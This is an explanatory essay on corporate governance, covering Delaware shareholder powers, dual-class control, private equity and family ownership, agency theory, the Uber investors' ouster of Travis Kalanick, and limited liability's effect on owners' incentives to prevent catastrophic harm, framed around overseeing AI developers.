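# Can Owners Keep a Company in Check? Private Equity, Family Firms and the Oversight of AI Developers

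## How managers, boards and owners oversee a company

Corporate governance is how people direct a company and hold those who run it to account. Managers run the business from day to day. A board of directors appoints and supervises the managers, and the shareholders, who own the company, elect the board. Some people regard owners as a last safeguard because they have their own money at stake and can replace the board if it fails to correct a serious mistake by managers. People have long asked whether this safeguard works in banks, factories and family businesses, and the same question now arises for companies that develop powerful artificial intelligence. The answer may depend on who needs protecting, since owners who protect the value of their company well can still do a poor job of protecting the public.

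### Who decides what

The board and its management team take charge of a company's strategy and operations, while shareholders vote on a short list of basic matters. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), a non-binding standard that this group of mostly rich countries revised in 2023, explains that shareholders differ in their interests, time horizons and abilities, that managers must decide quickly, and that nobody can run a company by referendum.

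Most large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so much of the American debate concerns that state's law. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, the board manages the business or directs those who manage it, unless the charter (the company's founding document) provides otherwise. In practice, the chief executive and other officers decide on products, hiring, budgets and everyday risks. Directors, most of whom have other jobs, choose and dismiss the chief executive, set pay and approve the largest commitments. They depend heavily on reports from the officers and employees they supervise, and the law protects them when they do so in good faith. This makes part-time oversight possible, but it can leave a board knowing little beyond what managers tell it.

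An owner who is unhappy with the chief executive usually has to act through the directors. *Gorman v. Salamone*, by the law firm Hodgson Russ, describes a 2015 case in which a Delaware court struck down a bylaw (an internal company rule) that let shareholders remove officers. The court reasoned that such a bylaw would keep directors from performing one of their most important functions. A charter can expressly give shareholders that power, but few outside investors find one that does.

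### The owners' levers

Shareholders' most powerful tool is the vote for directors. They elect directors at an annual meeting, and if thirteen months pass without one, the Delaware Code's *Subchapter VII. Meetings, Elections, Voting and Notice* allows any shareholder to ask the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, to order it. Unless a company sets a stricter rule, the candidates with the most votes win, so an unopposed candidate can be elected with a single vote. Withholding votes may therefore change nothing unless shareholders also run a candidate of their own.

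The holders of a majority of the votes can remove any director, or the entire board, between elections without giving a reason. A staggered board weakens this power. Its directors are divided into two or three groups, only one of which faces election each year, and shareholders can remove them early only for cause unless the charter allows removal without it. Someone who buys 60% of the shares may therefore have to win two annual elections before their nominees fill most of the seats. Mondaq's *Removal of Directors of a Delaware Corporation* notes that directors cannot remove a fellow director. Apart from shareholders, only a court can do so, after a felony conviction or a proven breach of loyalty.

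Shareholders also vote on fundamental changes. Mergers, most charter amendments and asset sales that the Delaware Code treats as major need a majority of all outstanding voting shares, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. But directors must first propose the deal, under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter IX. Merger, Consolidation or Conversion*, and *Subchapter VIII. Amendment of Certificate of Incorporation* has the same rule for charter changes. Directors can also reserve the right to drop the plan after shareholders have approved it. Shareholders can therefore block a sale of the company but can't force one. Some mergers need no vote, such as those in which the surviving company keeps its charter and existing shares unchanged and adds no more than 20% to its common stock. Shareholders can act on their own initiative only over the bylaws, subject to the limit set in *Gorman*.

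Large investors often bargain for further vetoes by contract. In the leading case, described in *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Moelis* (Davis, Duffy and colleagues, 2026), the investment bank Moelis signed an agreement just before its 2014 stock-market listing that required its founder's consent for 18 kinds of company action, including borrowing more than $20 million and issuing preferred stock. A shareholder sued nearly nine years later, and in 2024 the Court of Chancery held that several of the terms took too much authority from the board. According to the law firm Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling*, the decision cast doubt on thousands of agreements that gave private equity firms, founders and other influential investors a say over board decisions.

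Delaware's legislature responded the same year by adding a clause to the Delaware Code that lets a company make contracts with shareholders despite the board's general authority to manage. Akin Gump's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery in Moelis Stockholder-Agreement Dispute* explains that such contracts may restrict what the company does or require a stockholder's approval. In 2026 the state's Supreme Court reversed the Moelis ruling because the shareholder had sued too late, without deciding whether the founder's vetoes were valid under the older law. An investor negotiating today can rely on the new clause if the company wants the investment enough to agree to such a contract.

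Owners cannot use any of these powers well without information. A shareholder in a Delaware company may inspect its records after making a sworn demand that states a proper purpose, and may go to court if the company does not answer within five business days. These records include board minutes, annual financial statements for the past three years, and papers that directors received in connection with a decision. For most other documents, the shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential. An engineer's memo about a dangerous valve would usually have to meet this stricter test if it never reached the board. Big investors avoid the problem by negotiating for regular reports or a seat on the board.

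Refusing a company new money can influence it faster than any vote. A company that spends more than it earns has to return to investors, who can decline or attach conditions. This threat is weaker, however, when the company can raise money elsewhere. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter I. Formation*, shareholders have no right to buy newly issued shares unless the charter grants one, so if an investor holds back, the company may sell shares to someone else and reduce that investor's percentage.

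Shareholders can also sue, though most lawsuits begin after the loss. They often sue on the company's behalf, in which case any damages go to the company. Courts seldom second-guess a decision that directors made in good faith and with proper information. A company's charter may also free directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty, bad faith or knowing violations of law. A suit over a controlling owner's deal with the company will generally fail if independent directors or the disinterested shareholders approved the deal after full disclosure, or if its terms were fair.

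Finally, owners can sell their shares. In a listed company they need no one's permission, and heavy selling lowers the share price, which hurts managers who are paid in shares and makes a takeover cheaper. But the seller gives up its vote, and the buyer may care less about the problem. Shareholders of unlisted companies often face contractual limits on transfer or have trouble finding a buyer.

### Votes and money can come apart

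Economists distinguish control rights from cash-flow rights. Control rights are the power to make decisions, above all to elect and remove directors, while cash-flow rights are a claim to a share of the company's profits and value. Delaware law gives each share one vote by default, which ties the two kinds of rights together. A company's charter can separate them by creating classes of shares with different voting rights.

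Suppose a company has 100 shares. Its founders hold 10 of them, each with ten votes, and outside investors hold 90, each with one vote. The founders own 10% of the company but have 100 of the 190 votes, or about 53%. If a decision destroys $200 million of the company's value, the founders lose $20 million and the outsiders lose $180 million. Yet the founders alone can choose every director and, if the board is not staggered, remove the board.

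The outsiders keep some protection. A charter amendment that harms the rights of their class of shares needs approval from a majority of that class. The same rule protects the founders, because the outsiders cannot take votes away from the ten-vote shares without the founders' consent. The charter could also adopt cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind a few candidates. On a board of nine, the outsiders could then be sure of four seats, one short of a majority.

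With ten votes per share, founders need just over one-eleventh of the shares, about 9.1%, to outvote everyone else. The founders in the example are close to that threshold. If the company sold eleven more ordinary shares, the founders would have 100 votes and the other shareholders 101. Founders who want to raise money and stay in charge therefore have a motive to issue non-voting shares.

### Five kinds of owner

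**Dispersed shareholders** each hold a small part of a listed company, directly or through pension and index funds. They have power only when many of them vote the same way. Most can sell within seconds, but an index fund, which buys whatever is in a given stock-market index, has to keep its shares for as long as the company stays in the index. Purely dispersed ownership is rarer than textbooks once assumed. The World Economic Forum's *A Primer on Governance of the Family Enterprise* (2013) cites research on a representative sample of US public companies in which 96% had at least one holder of a large block of shares. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *The Power of Distinct Owners as Value Catalysts*, only about 0.02% of the more than 300 million companies worldwide are listed. These include many of the largest.

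**Private equity funds** buy control of companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money. A fund that owns most of the shares picks the directors, often from its own staff, and can replace a chief executive quickly. The fund has promised to return its investors' money, typically after about ten years, so before then it must sell each company to another business, another fund or the public through a stock-market listing.

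**Families** hold power through their shares, through extra votes and often through relatives in management. Strictly defined, a family firm is one whose founding family has enough votes to choose the directors. The World Economic Forum also includes any firm over which the family has significant influence, so counts of family firms vary. In one study it cites, families controlled 30% of the 20 largest public companies in each of 27 rich economies, while 36% were widely held. Families may stay for generations. They can leave by selling, but a sale may divide relatives who never chose to invest together, and a family that wants to keep control may have to forgo cash or growth.

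**Enterprise foundations** are self-governing bodies that control a business and have no owners who could sell them or vote out their trustees. Well-known examples are the Danish foundations behind the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk. A foundation typically holds a majority of the votes in the company, sometimes through a special class of shares, and its trustees vote according to the purposes the founder wrote down. A foundation can last indefinitely, and it can't easily sell its stake, since the founding documents may forbid a sale or the law may require official permission.

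**Founders with special shares** hold power as in the two-class example. Some AI developers also have this arrangement. These founders can stay in power as long as they keep the shares, unless the charter has a "sunset" clause that cancels the extra votes on a set date or at an event such as the founder's death. Many charters turn a ten-vote share into an ordinary one when its holder sells it. A founder who also owns ordinary shares can sell those first to raise money while giving up very few votes.

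A company can pass from one kind of owner to another. For example, a founder may leave the company to their family, who later sell it to a private equity fund. The fund may then list it on the stock market.

### Limited liability and the public benefit corporation

All these owners normally have limited liability, which means they can lose only what they invested, however much harm the company does. Suppose an explosion at a company worth $1 billion causes $5 billion of damage. The shares may become worthless, but the victims ordinarily cannot collect the other $4 billion from the shareholders, so they bear that loss themselves unless insurers or the state cover it. Delaware law makes an exception for shareholders' "own conduct or acts", so limited liability does not protect an owner who personally takes part in wrongdoing. A company's charter may also expressly impose more liability on shareholders,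 though few founders would choose this.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and a public purpose stated in the charter. An ordinary Delaware company's ultimate aim is value for its stockholders, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Converting to a Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* (2022).

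The duty lets directors put the public ahead of profit in a given case, but it is loose, and only shareholders can enforce it. Under the Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors satisfy it if their decision is informed, disinterested and one that at least one person of sound judgment would approve. They owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they weigh. Shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. The company must report on its public purpose at least every two years, but only to its shareholders unless its own rules require publication. Shareholders may also vote to remove the purpose from the charter if the board proposes it.

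### Two meanings of "third line of defence"

Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, describes the Three Lines Model, formerly the Three Lines of Defense, which most listed companies have adopted. The first line is the operating units, which provide the product and bear ultimate responsibility for its risks. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, who advise and challenge the operating units. The third line is the internal auditors, who are independent of senior management. They check whether the whole system works and report to the board.

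In the argument about owners, managers are the first line of defence, the board is the second and the owners are the third, and "third line of defence" has that meaning below. At a chemical company, the auditors might find that plants are skipping valve inspections and tell the board. If managers have put off the repairs to save money and the directors allow it, the risk manager's three lines can do nothing more. The owners could still replace the directors. But because the auditors' warning went to the board, a shareholder without a seat there may not learn about the valves until one fails.

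## The case for owners as the last check inside a company

If managers skip the valve repairs and the directors let them, only the owners are left inside the company to insist on the work. The argument that owners will do this rests on incentives. Managers make mistakes and sometimes put their own interests ahead of the company's. The directors who should stop them work part-time, depend on them for information and lose little when the company does badly. Owners lose their own money, which gives them a reason to step in, and they can vote the directors out.

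Economists developed most parts of this argument between 1976 and 1989, and company advisers repeat it in looser form. The law firm Ogier writes, for example, that regulators and auditors can only be a last line of defence against a failing board, and that non-executive directors and shareholders are much better placed to hold managers to account.

### Why managers need watching

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave the standard account of how the interests of managers and owners diverge. They treat the manager as an agent who makes decisions on behalf of other people, the principals. If both sides pursue their own interests, the agent will sometimes do things the principals would not want. The principals can spend money on controlling the agent through budget limits, pay schemes and operating rules. The agent can spend money on guarantees of good behaviour, which is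 called bonding. Some decisions will still differ from those that would serve the principals best, and the value lost is the "residual loss". Agency cost is the sum of the principals' spending on control, the agent's spending on bonding and the residual loss.

Jensen and Meckling's main example is a founder who sells part of her company and keeps running it. While she owns all of it, each dollar the company spends on thick carpets or overpriced supplies from a friend costs her a dollar. If she owns 95% of the shares, it costs her 95 cents, so she will spend a dollar of the company's money on something worth only 96 cents to her. The smaller her stake, the less she pays for these perks, and the more outside shareholders stand to gain from watching her. Jensen and Meckling doubted that perks were the most important part of the problem. A manager with a small stake also has less reason to look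 for new ventures or master a difficult technology, and that can leave the company worth far less than it could be.

Investors can anticipate this. Suppose a company is worth $100 million while the founder owns all of it, and she sells 40%. The buyers expect her to take an extra $10 million in perks, so they value the company at $90 million and pay $36 million for their shares instead of $40 million. Her remaining 60% is worth $54 million, which brings her total to $90 million, so she bears the whole loss in value. She gets the perks, but she values some of them at little more than 60 cents on the dollar. She therefore gains by agreeing in advance to an audit or a spending limit, as long as it costs less than the difference between what the perks cost the company and what they are worth to her. On this reasoning, founders who want outside money will often accept oversight even if no law requires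 it.

Jensen and Meckling explain why a manager with a small stake needs watching, but they do not show that shareholders with votes will do the watching, which the case for owners depends on. In their main analysis, they assume that the outsiders' shares carry no votes, and they leave the right to hire and fire the manager to a future paper.

Shareholders elect a board to oversee the company for them. Jensen and Meckling open with Adam Smith's complaint, from 1776, that company directors manage "other people's money" and cannot be expected to guard it as partners guard their own. Many directors now hold some shares, which gives them more reason to guard the money, though still less than partners have.

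### Why a large owner acts and a small one does not

Shareholders have a similar problem among themselves. Suppose that proper oversight of a company costs $5 million, for analysts, lawyers and a campaign to replace two directors, and adds $100 million to the company's value. A shareholder with 1% who paid for this would spend $5 million to gain $1 million, so she stays passive. If all the shareholders had 1% and split the bill, each would gain $950,000 after costs, but each would gain more by letting the others pay, which economists call free riding. A shareholder with 60% would gain $55 million after paying the whole bill, and can act without waiting for the others.

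Shleifer and Vishny (1986), in *Large Shareholders and Corporate Control*, built a model of this situation and found that a large minority shareholder partly solves the problem. Edmans and Holderness (2017), in *Blockholders*, a survey of research on large shareholders, reduce the idea to a line of algebra. A shareholder steps in if

c ≤ α × Δ

where c is what it costs her to intervene, α is her fraction of the company and Δ is the value that the intervention adds. In the example the break-even stake is 5 divided by 100, or 5%. Someone with 10% would therefore want to act, though she would have to win over other shareholders to get her way.

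Even the 60% owner does less oversight than the shareholders as a group would like. If oversight cost her $70 million and added $100 million to the company's value, her share of the gain would be only $60 million, so she would not do it. Judged only by the company's value and the cost of oversight, the ideal company therefore has a single owner. But by that measure, a cheaper valve that raised profits and endangered the neighbours would also be an improvement.

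Even a small percentage stake in a very large company can give a shareholder reason to intervene. Some interventions, such as ending perks, save roughly the same sum whatever the company's size, so the shareholder's incentive depends on her percentage stake. Others, such as a restructuring, raise value in proportion to the company's size, so the dollar value of her stake matters more. A shareholder with 1% of a $500 billion company would gain $100 million from a change that raised its value by 2%, and could justify spending $5 million on it. Other investments can also affect whether an owner intervenes. A fund with a small staff and stakes in hundreds of companies may pass up an intervention that would pay for itself because its staff are busy with other companies.

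Being able to sell shares easily can weaken or strengthen a shareholder's incentive to reform a company. A shareholder who finds a problem may be able to sell before anyone else notices, which Edmans and Holderness call cutting and running, and this makes an expensive fight less attractive. But a liquid market also lets a would-be reformer buy more shares before the price reflects the reform, so she profits more if it succeeds. Large shareholders can also influence managers without visibly acting, since a manager who fears a sell-off or a contested election may behave better to avoid one. This makes their influence hard to measure, because a quiet shareholder may be keeping managers in line by threat or may not be paying attention.

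Michael Jensen later took this reasoning much further, treating scattered ownership as a flaw in the design of the ordinary listed company. His 1989 article "The Eclipse of the Public Corporation" argued that such companies had outlived their usefulness in many sectors and that the new forms of ownership promoted by private equity firms would probably replace them. Debt was an important part of these new forms because, as Jensen had argued in 1986, managers with spare cash tend to waste it on needless expansion, and heavy borrowing forces them to pay it out. A buyout therefore combines an owner who holds most of the shares with debt repayments that managers cannot easily put off. *Eclipse of the Public Corporation or Eclipse of the Public Markets?*, a later look back at the article, finds that some of Jensen's predictions came true and that other important ones did not. Only measurement can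 show whether private equity owners actually oversee managers better.

A large stake doesn't make an owner good at oversight, either. Someone with $60 million at stake in a chemical company will care about its valves but may know nothing about them. INSEAD Knowledge's *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, a response to the AI developer's 2023 boardroom crisis, agrees that the owners of private companies play a much more active part than those of listed ones, setting the mission and making sure that effective directors take charge of it. But it describes ownership as a skill that owners must either keep improving or delegate.

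### Boards that no outsider can dismiss

Nonprofits have boards but no shareholders, so they give some idea of what owners contribute. In *Nonprofit Boards are Weird*, Holden Karnofsky, who has served on the boards of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and several other organisations, says he thinks work goes well when the person with power over it also pays close attention to it, is clearly responsible for it and faces consequences if it goes badly. A nonprofit board has the power but very little of the other three. Its members have other jobs and spend only a few hours a year on the role. They meet every few months, often to an agenda that the staff have largely set. They can dismiss the chief executive or dissolve the organisation by majority vote, yet they often know almost nothing about it.

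Only the other board members can dismiss a nonprofit director. At a company, shareholders who gain or lose money with its performance can replace the board. Karnofsky adds that company directors at least know they are collectively responsible for financial value, while nonprofit directors have a vague mission statement. If the mission is to help animals everywhere, one director may want to move the budget from dogs to farm animals and another may think that would betray the founders, so they will judge the same chief executive differently. Poor performance may also go unnoticed for longer at a nonprofit, because it does not necessarily lead to financial trouble or unhappy shareholders.

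Karnofsky has no experience of company boards and guesses that about half of what he says applies to them. Shareholders add a consequence for failure, but they are most likely to punish financial failure. A board that no investor can dismiss may be inattentive for years, but it is also free to turn down money for the sake of its purpose.

### Owners who cannot walk away

Owners may also keep a company honest without dismissing anyone. David Reeb (2026), a professor at the National University of Singapore, begins his argument in *Family Governance is Not the Problem* with the people who commit themselves to a company. Suppliers retool their factories for one customer, employees learn skills that are useless elsewhere, and towns turn over local resources to a plant. The company could then exploit them, and courts cannot enforce most of the understandings that matter in a long relationship.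 People who foresee this invest less or stay away. Reeb says the problem is credibility, not monitoring. Every company promises to behave well, so people want to know whether anyone would suffer for breaking the promise.

A founding family would suffer from a scandal at its company. Most of its wealth may be in that one company, in a stake too large to sell before the scandal breaks. Its name stays attached to the company even after a sale, and outsiders know whom to blame because they can see who makes the decisions. Dispersed shareholders have none of this exposure, since they can sell early and nobody knows who they are.

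Reeb's evidence comes from industrial companies in the Russell 3000, a broad US share index, between 2001 and 2017. Families controlled 89% of the companies with two classes of shares. In these family-controlled companies, the average family held about 30% of the cash-flow rights and 58% of the votes. Institutions held about 4 percentage points more of the freely traded shares than Reeb would otherwise expect, and outside shareholders earned about 2.5 to 3.4 percentage points a year more than in companies with one class of shares and no controlling family. Critics think the extra votes encourage families to exploit everyone else, but if families did so on a large scale, professional investors should have avoided these companies.

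These figures are about investors and are little evidence of whether families keep their word to employees or towns. When sales in an industry fell sharply, returns at family firms were 4.4 percentage points lower than at other firms, which fits the theory poorly. Reeb takes this as a sign that the higher returns in good times are a reward for risk, and accepts that controlling owners protect their own interests in a downturn. But a downturn is when employees and suppliers most need the family to keep its word. The mechanism is weaker still for people whose injuries nobody connects with the company. If a plant slowly contaminates a well and no one traces the source, the family's reputation doesn't suffer.

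### How Uber's investors removed Travis Kalanick

In June 2017 a group of investors forced out Travis Kalanick, the co-founder and chief executive of the ride-hailing company Uber. They had large stakes and a seat on the board, while Kalanick had most of the formal power. Much of the detail comes from the *Verified Complaint* (2017) in a lawsuit that Benchmark, one of the investors, later filed against Kalanick, so it gives only one side's allegations.

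Benchmark, a venture capital firm, first invested in Uber in February 2011. By 2017 it held about 13% of the shares and 20% of the votes. BuzzFeed News' *Uber Shareholders Defend Former CEO And Ask Rebel Investor To Leave Board* valued that stake at nearly $9 billion. Kalanick held 10% of the shares and 16% of the votes, but a contract among Uber's main shareholders mattered more than the vote counts. Under the contract, holders of a special class of shares chose four of the board's eight members, and Kalanick and his allies owned most of those shares. In June 2016 Benchmark agreed to add three more seats and let Kalanick choose who would fill them. Benchmark believes the change would have failed without its votes.

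Benchmark says it would have refused if Kalanick had told it what he knew. Uber was then buying a self-driving vehicle start-up at an estimated cost of $680 million. According to court filings that Benchmark cites, the start-up's founder had told Kalanick in March 2016 that he had five discs of information from Google, his former employer. Uber executives had also allegedly obtained the medical records of a passenger whom a driver had raped in India in 2014. Since at least 2014, Uber had used a tool called Greyball to show officials a fake version of its app, which kept them from catching drivers in places that had banned the service. Bill Gurley, the Benchmark partner on Uber's board, was in regular contact with Kalanick when the three seats came up, but Benchmark says he heard about none of this.

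The public found out in the first half of 2017. In February a former engineer, Susan Fowler, published an account of sexual harassment at Uber, and Waymo, previously Google's self-driving car division, sued the company over stolen trade secrets. The New York Times reported on Greyball in March, and the story of the medical records broke in early June. On June 13 Uber released the recommendations of an investigation led by Eric Holder, a former US attorney general. The first recommendation was to "review and reallocate" Kalanick's responsibilities.

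A week later two venture capitalists took a letter to Kalanick at a Chicago hotel. Fortune's *Read the Investor Letter That Gave Uber CEO Travis Kalanick a Kick* (2019) reproduces it in full. Benchmark and four other investors, who together held about 40% of the votes and 28% of the shares, asked Kalanick to resign immediately and permanently. They also wanted independent directors in two of his three extra seats, a board-led search for a new chief executive, and an experienced chief financial officer, which they said Uber had deliberately done without for more than two years. Kalanick resigned that evening.

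The investors had no real legal power to dismiss Kalanick while his allies Garrett Camp and Ryan Graves supported him on the board, as Axios' *Group of Uber investors wants a new CEO* pointed out at the time. They relied on a threat instead. Benchmark says it held off from suing Kalanick for fraud, and from joining other large shareholders in a public campaign to remove him, because of the promises he made when he resigned. Kalanick was already at the centre of several scandals, so he had good reason to avoid a public fight with his own backers.

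So large owners can force out a founder whom they cannot outvote, but they may take a long time to try. The letter came four months after Fowler's post and about two and a half years after the events in India. If Benchmark knew as little as it says, an investor with a fifth of the votes and a board seat learned of serious misconduct from the press; otherwise, it tolerated the misconduct while its stake was growing. Fortune (2017) notes that Benchmark publicly supported Kalanick for some time before it changed its mind. Venture firms also compete to back founders, and Axios' *Uber after Travis* judged that each of the five had taken a big risk with its reputation. The investors raised ethics as well as money in the letter, but they wrote it only once the harm to employees and passengers had become a threat to the business.

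Two days after resigning, Kalanick appointed himself to one of the three extra seats, and he put off signing the agreement that would have limited his choice for the other two. Benchmark sued him in August and told Uber's staff that it had "waited and waited" while things got worse. According to Xconomy's *Letter To Uber Staff*, Benchmark thought it should have sued sooner. Some other shareholders sided with Kalanick and asked Benchmark to leave the board. BuzzFeed News reported that they said they had buyers ready for three-quarters of its stake.

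### Five conditions

For owners to work as a third line of defence, they need information, power, motive, independence from managers, and time.

Owners have to learn of a serious error while someone can still correct it, which usually requires a source that the managers do not control. Benchmark's experience suggests that a board seat may not be enough.

Owners also need enough votes or contractual rights to replace the directors against the managers' wishes. Investors who lack these powers can still bargain, as Uber's did, but the outcome depends on how much the managers fear a fight.

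Owners' motive to correct an error depends on whether the error will cost them more than correcting it would. Only losses that reach the owners count, and limited liability caps those losses. If skipping valve repairs saves $10 million a year and an explosion would mostly hurt the neighbours, owners who know everything and hold every vote may still prefer to skip the repairs.

An owner has no independence from management when a founder both runs the company and controls its votes, because the owner who should correct the manager is the same person. An investor may be only partly independent if they are a relative or friend of the chief executive, or if they need the goodwill of other founders to win their next deal.

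Finally, the owners have to act faster than the damage spreads. Replacing a board can take weeks if one owner has a majority and the directors' terms aren't staggered, and more than a year if they are. That may be quick enough for a bad acquisition or a failing product line, but it is too slow for an explosion.

All five conditions have to hold at once. If each held independently in four cases out of five, all five would hold in only about a third of cases. In practice the conditions are not independent, and some conflict. An owner close enough to the managers to hear of trouble early may also be too close to act against them.

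## The case against relying on owners

An owner who knows about every danger in a company, holds all the votes and has plenty of time may still decide that prevention costs too much. Economists who study accidents have explained why this can happen even when prevention would cost society less than the accidents. Other critics point out that the controlling owner may be the manager who needs watching, or may take money from the other shareholders. They also point out that close supervision can discourage good managers. Some deny that shareholders own large companies.

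### Losses that owners do not bear

Lawyers call people and companies "judgment proof" when they cannot pay the damages a court orders. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analysed how this affects their behaviour before an accident. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether the court orders her to pay $30,000 or $100,000, so the larger sum does not make her more careful. She may also take up a dangerous activity that she would avoid if she had to pay for all the harm. In Shavell's example, an electricity company with assets of $100 million builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage.

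Suppose a company spends x on care, and the chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. The accident would do harm L, and the company has assets y. Society does best when the company chooses x to minimise

x + p(x) × L

but a company that must pay for any accident it causes, and is indifferent to risk as such, minimises

x + p(x) × y

If y is smaller than L, the company usually spends too little on care, and if y is small enough, it spends nothing. But a company that expects an accident to bankrupt it may spend too much on care, because part of that money would otherwise go to victims. *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* argues that this cannot happen when care only makes accidents less severe, not less likely.

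Suppose a company worth $1 trillion runs a 1% risk each year of an accident that would cost $20 trillion, including the loss of the company itself. It could remove the risk for $30 billion a year. Society's expected loss is 1% of $20 trillion, or $200 billion a year, so the precaution is worth nearly seven times its cost. But the owners can lose only their $1 trillion, so their expected loss is $10 billion a year. They would refuse to pay for the precaution because it would leave them $20 billion a year worse off.

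Concentrated ownership does not make the precaution worthwhile for owners. A sole owner compares a cost of $30 billion with a benefit of $10 billion, and a shareholder with 10% compares $3 billion with $1 billion, so both would lose money on it. Better oversight could even make things worse. If a conscientious chief executive bought the precaution anyway, an attentive owner would replace her for spending the owners' money on her own ends, which Jensen and Meckling would count as an agency cost.

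The conflict is much smaller when the company can pay for the harm. If the worst accident cost $500 billion and the courts made the company pay all of it, the owners would want every precaution that society should want. They would also buy the $30 billion precaution against the larger accident if their company were worth more than $3 trillion, because 1% of its value would be more than the precaution costs.

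Borrowing widens the gap. If lenders have supplied $600 billion of the trillion-dollar company's funds, its shares are worth $400 billion, and the shareholders' expected loss from the accident falls to $4 billion a year. Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 article *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* adds that lenders with security over a bankrupt company's assets collect before accident victims do, and other lenders share what remains with the victims. They thought that companies bought with heavy debt in the 1980s had an unusually strong incentive to take excessive risks, since they had few net assets and needed cash. The debt that Jensen valued for disciplining managers can therefore give owners less reason to protect outsiders.

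Owners can also close a company before slow harm comes to light. Hansmann and Kraakman note that US states commonly let victims sue former shareholders for three to five years after a company dissolves. If a chemical takes twenty years to cause illness, its victims could fall ill too late to sue.

### Making owners pay for more of the harm

Hansmann and Kraakman propose ending limited liability for torts, which are wrongs such as injuring a bystander, while keeping it for debts to lenders and others who chose to deal with the company. Each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to her shares. If the trillion-dollar company's owners had another $4 trillion, they would have $5 trillion at stake and an expected loss of $50 billion a year. They would buy the precaution, even though they could pay for only a quarter of the damage from the accident.

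As Hansmann and Kraakman concede, this only moves the limit to the point where the shareholders themselves go bankrupt. Rich owners might also sell dangerous companies to people with little else to lose. Companies already do something similar, for instance by putting hazardous work into separate subsidiaries.

Defenders of limited liability can answer that few accidents exhaust a company's insurance. In a 1990 interview with Hansmann and Kraakman, an underwriter at the insurer Aetna estimated that only about 100 claims a year exhausted the cover on some 350,000 policies for all but the largest US businesses. The figure may understate the problem, because victims may settle for less than the policy limit when they know the company has little more to pay them even if they win in court. A year of ordinary claims also provides almost no evidence about a catastrophe that might happen once in a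 century.

The rule courts use to assign liability also matters. Suppose a company with $100 million in assets has a 2% yearly risk of causing a $300 million accident, and a safety system costing $1.5 million a year would halve that risk. The system would save society an expected $3 million a year. If the company must pay for every accident it causes, the system saves its owners only 1% of $100 million, or $1 million, so they don't buy it. If the company must pay only when it was negligent, buying the system frees them from the whole 2% risk of paying and saves them $2 million, so they buy it. Shavell therefore finds the problem less severe under a negligence rule. That rule would not persuade the owners of the trillion-dollar company, because their precaution already removes the whole risk and so saves them the same amount under either rule.

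Shavell also considers compulsory insurance. A fair premium for the trillion-dollar company would be $200 billion a year, and its owners would spend $30 billion on the precaution to avoid paying it. But this works only if the insurer can check that the company has taken the precaution. If it cannot, the company pays the same premium however careless it is, and may take less care than it would with its own assets at risk. In any case, no insurer could pay out $20 trillion.

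Regulators can order the precaution directly if they know enough to identify it, and the prospect of prison may deter people whom the threat of damages does not. These remedies can close much of the gap between the owners' losses and society's, but they rely on courts, insurers and governments. Without them, even perfectly informed owners have no financial reason to close the gap.

### When the owner runs the company

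The case for relying on owners assumes that someone other than the manager holds the votes. A founder who runs the company and holds most of the votes can misjudge a danger and remove a director who objects. The other shareholders can sell their shares or sue, but they cannot outvote her. Edmans and Holderness deal mainly with large shareholders who are not officers of the company, so much of the theory in their survey does not apply to her.

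A founder with a large stake in her company has far more to lose than a hired manager, which gives her a good reason not to be lazy or extravagant. But her stake does less to prevent honest mistakes. If she sincerely believes that her product is safe, she will still believe it when she votes her shares.

Large owners who do not manage the company may use their power to enrich themselves. One way is to move money out of the company, for example through a contract with another business they own, which economists call "tunnelling". Suppose an owner holds 10% of a company's shares but most of its votes, and has it pay her own supply firm $50 million more than the goods are worth. She loses $5 million as a shareholder and gains $50 million as a supplier, while the other shareholders lose $45 million. She would still gain $20 million overall if she held 60% of the shares, and would gain nothing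 only if she held all of them.

Conflicts of interest can also affect how investors vote. Edmans and Holderness cite research in which mutual funds sided with underperforming managers to keep those managers' business, and a union's pension fund voted for directors who favoured labour. They add that an owner with most of her fortune in one company may turn down risky projects that diversified investors would welcome. People living near the company might prefer her caution, at least if an accident that injured them would also ruin her financially.

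Some benefits of control, such as the prestige of owning part of a sports team, do not harm the other shareholders. Edmans and Holderness also point to a study of sales in which the buyer of a large block paid more per share than the market price after the sale was announced. The premium suggests that the buyer expected private benefits, yet the price of the other shares rose too. Perhaps those benefits did not come at the other shareholders' expense, or better oversight outweighed them. A founder can also bring in other large investors to limit her own power, which may get her a better price for her shares.

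Rules against interference by large shareholders may protect small shareholders but give managers more room for abuse, which Becht et al., in a survey of corporate governance research, call a fundamental dilemma. Burkart and Panunzi (2001), in *Agency Conflicts, Ownership Concentration and Legal Shareholder Protection*, likewise conclude that a large shareholder who is separate from the manager can both protect and hurt small shareholders. Neither restricting large owners nor giving them more freedom helps when the owner is also the manager, because there is no separate owner.

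### When oversight discourages managers

An owner who monitors managers in good faith and intervenes only to raise profits may still do damage. In *Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm*, Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi (1997) argue that tight control discourages managers from showing initiative, even if each intervention makes sense at the time.

Suppose a manager can look for a new product. The search has a 50% chance of success and would take effort that she values at $1 million. Her favourite version of the product would earn the company $20 million and bring her prestige that she values at $3 million. A plainer version would earn $22 million and bring her no prestige. If she finds the product, a watchful owner will insist on the plainer version. The manager foresees this and does not search, which costs the company an expected gain of about $11 million. If she expected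 to get her way, the search would be worth $1.5 million to her, which is more than the effort, so she would search.

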